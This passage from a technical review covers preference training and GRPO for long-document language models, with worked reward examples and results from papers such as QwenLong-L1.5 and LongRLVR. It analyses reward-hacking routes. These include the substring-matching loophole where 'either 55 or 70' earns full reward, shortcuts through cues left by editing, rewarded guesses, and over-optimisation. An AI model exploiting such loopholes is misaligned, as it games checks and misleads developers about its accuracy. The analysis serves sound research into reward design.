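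The other part of the objection is that editing leaves traces. TrueBrief's paraphrasing prompt instructs the model to preserve a sentence's meaning and allows it to add relevant details, but never calls for a false statement. Many rejected summaries are therefore probably longer and more ornate than the preferred ones, and the policy can lower the loss by learning not to embellish. This habit is useful for summaries and may explain some of the gain, but it would not help a model that misreads 55 as 70.

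A developer can test for traces of editing by checking whether a small classifier can pick out the edited answer without seeing the document. If it does much better than chance, the policy can use the same cue. One remedy is to run the correct answer through the same editor with instructions to leave the facts unchanged. A stricter remedy is to make a second copy of the document in which the limit is 70. Each answer is then preferred for one copy and rejected for the other, so the policy can't identify the preferred answer from the answers alone. In a long document, the developer has to change every passage that mentions or implies the old figure.

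Neither remedy makes the errors realistic. To do that, the developer could read a hundred of the model's own wrong answers, count the kinds of mistake, and introduce them in the same proportions when editing. If the model mostly quotes a superseded limit from an earlier chapter, the edit should insert that limit rather than a random number.

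## Training without long-document preference pairs

Developers can avoid choosing rejected responses for long documents by running preference training only on short prompts and hoping the benefit carries over, or by using reinforcement learning on questions with known answers.

### Short pairs only

Meta used only short preference pairs for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that supervised fine-tuning on short data alone clearly damaged performance on long inputs, and that mixing in 0.1% of synthetic long examples gave the best balance. DPO on short pairs did not cause this damage, provided that the fine-tuned model was already good at long tasks. Meta's researchers suspect this is because DPO took fewer update steps than fine-tuning. They give no figures for the DPO result and claim only that short pairs did no damage.

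Alibaba's Qwen team also trained without long-document preference pairs. *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives two reasons. Reinforcement learning on long inputs takes a lot of computation, and few reward models could score long tasks properly, which makes it hard to choose rejected responses.

A month later, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2025) published measurements for models that accept up to a million tokens in *Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*. They fine-tuned the models on inputs of up to 262,144 tokens, then applied a method similar to DPO to preference pairs of at most 8,192 tokens. The table gives scores out of ten on LongBench-Chat, a set of open-ended questions about long texts.

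| Model | Before preference training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M | 7.32 | 8.08 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct-1M | 8.56 | 8.76 |
| Qwen2.5-Turbo | 7.60 | 8.34 |

Training on short pairs can therefore improve answers about long documents. But no model was trained on long pairs for comparison, and clearer or fuller answers can score higher without being more accurate.

The SoLoPO experiments compared DPO on short pairs with DPO on long pairs, and only the short pairs lowered the LongBench v2 score. However, all the pairs came from one set of multi-step questions, so they may have narrowed the model's abilities more than general-purpose pairs would.

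Short pairs can teach a model to follow instructions and write clearly, but they can't contain the errors that only long documents cause, such as missing an annex 200 pages after the main rule. The model has to learn to avoid those errors during fine-tuning, which requires correct long-document answers. Yang and colleagues got these answers from a system that searched each document and read it piece by piece. A developer who already has long pairs can use both kinds, since Zhang and colleagues found that mixing LongReward's pairs with short ones kept most of the benefit of each.

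Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025) is a possible counterexample. After preference training, this 3-billion-parameter model was better at mathematics, chat and other tasks but worse on long-context tests such as RULER. The developers traced the loss to an earlier stage, training on 140 billion tokens of general reasoning examples. They also note that their preference pairs were no longer than 24,000 tokens. They don't report the size of the loss or a run that separates the two possible causes, so short pairs may have contributed.

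To restore long-context performance, Hugging Face averaged the parameters of several preference-trained checkpoints. It then merged the result with an earlier checkpoint that still handled long inputs well, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1 respectively. The merged model recovered the base model's RULER score on inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. This method needs no long preference pairs or further training, but it can only restore an ability that an earlier checkpoint had.

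### Scoring a group of answers

The usual reinforcement learning method for long documents is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of $G$ answers. A program compares each with a reference answer and gives it a reward $r_i$, typically 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The answer's advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

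Training raises the log-probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the advantage. Every answer that scores below the group's average serves as a rejected response, so nobody has to choose one.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the question about tank T-7. Chunk 1 gives the old limit of 70 megapascals, and chunk 2 gives the current limit of 55.

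| Answer | How the policy reached it | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | Reads both chunks | 1 | +1 |
| 70 | Misses the repair | 0 | −1 |
| 55 | Finds neither chunk and guesses | 1 | +1 |
| 70 | Reads both chunks but mixes up the dates | 0 | −1 |

The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. If only one of the four answers had been right, its advantage would have been +1.73 and the others' −0.58 each. Training therefore reinforces a rare success as strongly as it discourages a rare failure. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group.

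GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards avoids several difficulties of building pairs because the answers are on-policy and the program scoring them doesn't have to read the document. But Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* that this method is a form of preference training between correct and incorrect answers. It still trains against rejected responses, so it can share DPO's problems.

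### QwenLong-L1 and its successor

Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *QwenLong-L1*, applied this method to about 1,600 questions on documents of up to 60,000 tokens. They first fine-tuned two reasoning models on 5,300 worked answers from a stronger model. They then ran reinforcement learning with eight answers per question, starting with inputs of up to 20,000 tokens and moving on to longer ones. An answer received the reward if it matched the reference exactly or if a small judge model rated the two as equivalent. The table gives averages over seven sets of document questions. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that, among other changes, skips groups of answers in which all rewards are equal.

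| Training | 14B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.2 | 65.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 65.0 | 68.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 68.2 | 70.3 |
| Fine-tuning, then DAPO | 68.3 | 70.7 |

Reinforcement learning added about three points to the smaller model's average and two to the larger model's. Fine-tuning had already provided most of the larger model's gain. Six of the seven test sets have only 200 questions, so each average has a sampling error of about one point.

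The successor, *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), used 14,100 questions with inputs of up to 120,000 tokens. Its developers found that people struggled to write hard questions about texts longer than 32,000 tokens and to verify the answers thoroughly, so they generated the questions programmatically. For numerical questions, for example, they combined tables from many documents into a database, ran a query on it, and used the result as the reference answer. They discarded questions that a model could answer without the document, and questions that it always got wrong after they added irrelevant documents. With GRPO, much of the labelling work therefore goes into building questions with known answers rather than choosing worse answers.

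Plain GRPO raised a 30-billion-parameter reasoning model's average over six tests from 61.9 to 67.2, and the full recipe raised it to 71.8. More than half of the total gain came from one test, MRCR, in which the model must find the right item among similar ones in a long artificial conversation. On LongBench v2, plain GRPO and the full recipe both raised the score from 49.1 to 55.3, so the additional techniques did not improve the final score there.

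The reward also has a loophole, because a rule first checks whether the output contains the reference answer, and only outputs that fail this check go to the judge model. If the rule checks the whole answer, "It is either 55 or 70 megapascals" earns the full reward whichever value is correct. The same weakness of substring matching complicated the evaluation of SeaLong, but here the policy can learn to exploit it.

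As with preference pairs, the training set needs some documents without the evidence, with abstention as the reference answer. Otherwise the model is never rewarded for answering "the document does not say."

### Right answers without evidence

In the tank example, GRPO rewards the guess as much as the answer that used both chunks. Discarding questions that the model can answer from memory helps, but it doesn't prevent lucky guesses, which are common on multiple-choice questions. Of QwenLong-L1's 1,600 training questions, 600 were multiple-choice.

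*LoongRL* (2025) describes a way to make guessing harder by hiding the real question in the long text. The model has to follow a chain of keys through the text to find the question, but once it has found it, it can still guess the answer.

A more direct solution is to reward the evidence. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, have the policy list the chunks it considers relevant before it answers. A program compares the list with the chunks known to be needed and computes a score, $F$, from precision $P$ (the share of listed chunks that are needed) and recall $R$ (the share of needed chunks that are listed). The total reward is

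$$r=r_{\text{ans}}+\eta F+(1-\eta)\,r_{\text{ans}}F,\qquad F=\frac{5PR}{4P+R}.$$

The score gives more weight to recall, because missing one essential passage can ruin an answer. The constant $\eta$ is 0.1, so most of the evidence reward depends on also getting the answer right. In the tank example, the rewards become:

| Answer | Chunks listed | $F$ | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55, from both chunks | 1, 2 | 1 | 2.00 | +1.52 |
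| 70, misses the repair | 1 | 0.56 | 0.06 | −0.92 |
| 55, a guess | 3 | 0 | 1.00 | +0.27 |
| 70, mixes up the dates | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.10 | −0.87 |

Training still makes the guess more probable, but the update toward it is now less than a fifth the size of the update toward the answer based on evidence. The answer that mixes up the dates gets almost no credit for finding the right chunks.

The evidence reward matters most when all the answers are wrong. Without it, the group teaches nothing. With it, the rewards differ slightly, and dividing by their small standard deviation turns these differences into full-sized advantages. Chen, Shieh and Bing also prove that the answer reward alone gives only a weak signal for selecting a needed chunk if the policy rarely finds the other evidence that makes the chunk useful. If $s_j$ is the policy's score for a needed chunk and $p_j$ its probability of selecting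 that chunk, then

$$0\le\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{ans}}]}{\partial s_j}\le p_j(1-p_j)\,\delta_j\,q_j.$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the most that adding the chunk can improve the expected answer reward, and $q_j$ is the probability that the policy has already selected the other chunks that make this one useful. Suppose a question needs four chunks, and the policy selects each independently with probability 20%. Then $q_j$ is 0.8%, and only 1.3% of groups of eight answers include an answer with all four chunks.

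The training set contained 46,000 questions about documents of 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B-1M on the question-answering part of RULER, on LongBench v2, and on LongReason, a synthetic test of reasoning over long texts.

| Training | RULER questions | LongBench v2 | LongReason |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.2 | 40.2 | 73.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 72.2 | 39.6 | 71.2 |
| GRPO, answer reward only | 73.2 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
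| GRPO, answer and evidence reward | 88.9 | 46.5 | 78.4 |

Two smaller models scored 12 to 13 points higher on RULER and 4 to 6 points higher on LongBench v2 with the evidence reward than with the answer reward alone. This is the strongest result in this area in favor of checking the evidence. An answer reward alone can also help, since plain GRPO gained five points in the *QwenLong-L1.5* experiments. Those experiments started from a model that already reasoned at length, while Chen and colleagues started from ordinary instruction-tuned models.

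Rewarding only the evidence led to over-optimisation. The LongBench v2 score rose quickly at first and later fell. Removing the hard questions lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's LongBench v2 score from 38.6 to 35.8, whereas removing hard pairs improved chat performance in the DPO experiments by Gao, Li and colleagues.

The evidence labels can miss relevant chunks because a large model wrote each question from a cluster of passages with similar content and chose the needed chunks from the same cluster. If an annex outside the cluster changes the answer, the reference answer is wrong and the program penalises the policy for listing the annex. LongPO, which has the same first author, has a similar weakness because each of its questions comes from a single chunk. The program also checks only what the policy lists, so a policy can name the right chunks and then guess the answer.

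*Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a finer reward that partly addresses this. The policy receives separate rewards for adding, dropping and linking evidence, weighted 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, compared with 1.0 for the answer. The 9,000 training questions include examples that can't be answered from a single chunk. The design includes a comparison with a reward for the final list of evidence, which is the right way to test whether the intermediate steps need their own rewards.

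### Correct steps in wrong answers

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If the policy reads two chunks correctly but then mixes up their dates, training penalizes the correct reading as much as the mistake.

Long documents probably make this worse, because right and wrong answers draw on the same passages. *QwenLong-L1.5* used ROUGE-L to measure the overlap in wording between a model's correct and incorrect answers. The score was 45.4 for questions about financial reports and 27.7 for competition mathematics with short prompts. This fits the explanation, though shared wording doesn't prove that the shared steps are correct.

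The result can be likelihood displacement, as in DPO. Deng and colleagues applied a single GRPO update to one short mathematics problem at a time, starting from the same model each time. Some correct answers became less probable, and others barely gained. Gains were smallest when the wrong answers were nearly right, or were right but in the wrong format. Training against wrong answers is still useful. Ignoring them all usually helped the correct answers gain probability, but it lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five mathematics tests from 41.1 to 39.8. Reducing the penalty only on the tokens that did most harm to correct answers raised the average to 41.9.

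The closest evidence for documents comes from models that answer questions by searching for texts. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracks the probability of correct answers during GRPO training. Between steps 60 and 120, it fell steadily while the reward kept rising, so a developer watching only the reward would not yet have noticed the problem. After about step 120, the probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and training collapsed. By step 140, about 60% of the wrong attempts began with a search that found the same documents as a correct attempt, so training was penalising good searches.

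The remedy is a penalty that applies only when a search or an answer loses probability, and only to the tokens responsible. It prevented the collapse and improved average results over plain GRPO by 45% on a 3-billion-parameter model and 37% on a 7-billion-parameter one. The gains are so large partly because the plain GRPO runs were unstable.

*QwenLong-L1.5* uses a coarser remedy based on entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When the average entropy rises above an upper limit, training ignores all below-average answers. When it falls below a lower limit, training uses them again. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 59.4, compared with 56.1 for plain GRPO. The paper acknowledges that the method stabilises training but doesn't identify which steps of an answer were at fault.

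### Summaries have no answer key

A program can check an answer like "55 megapascals" against a reference, but it can't check a summary as easily because a good summary can take many forms. *QwenLong-L1.5* acknowledges that its reward works less well on open-ended tasks and suggests training a model to grade answers against a detailed rubric. That model would have to know what the document contains, so judging long-document answers would still be difficult.

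GRPO can also amplify a judge's noise. Suppose four equally good summaries get scores of 7.9, 8.0, 8.0 and 8.1 because the judge is slightly inconsistent. Their advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Summaries with scores of 2, 5, 5 and 8 would get the same advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group. *QwenLong-L1.5* instead divides by the standard deviation of all rewards for the same type of task in the training batch, to stabilise training on a mixture of tasks. This would also keep tiny score differences between summaries small.
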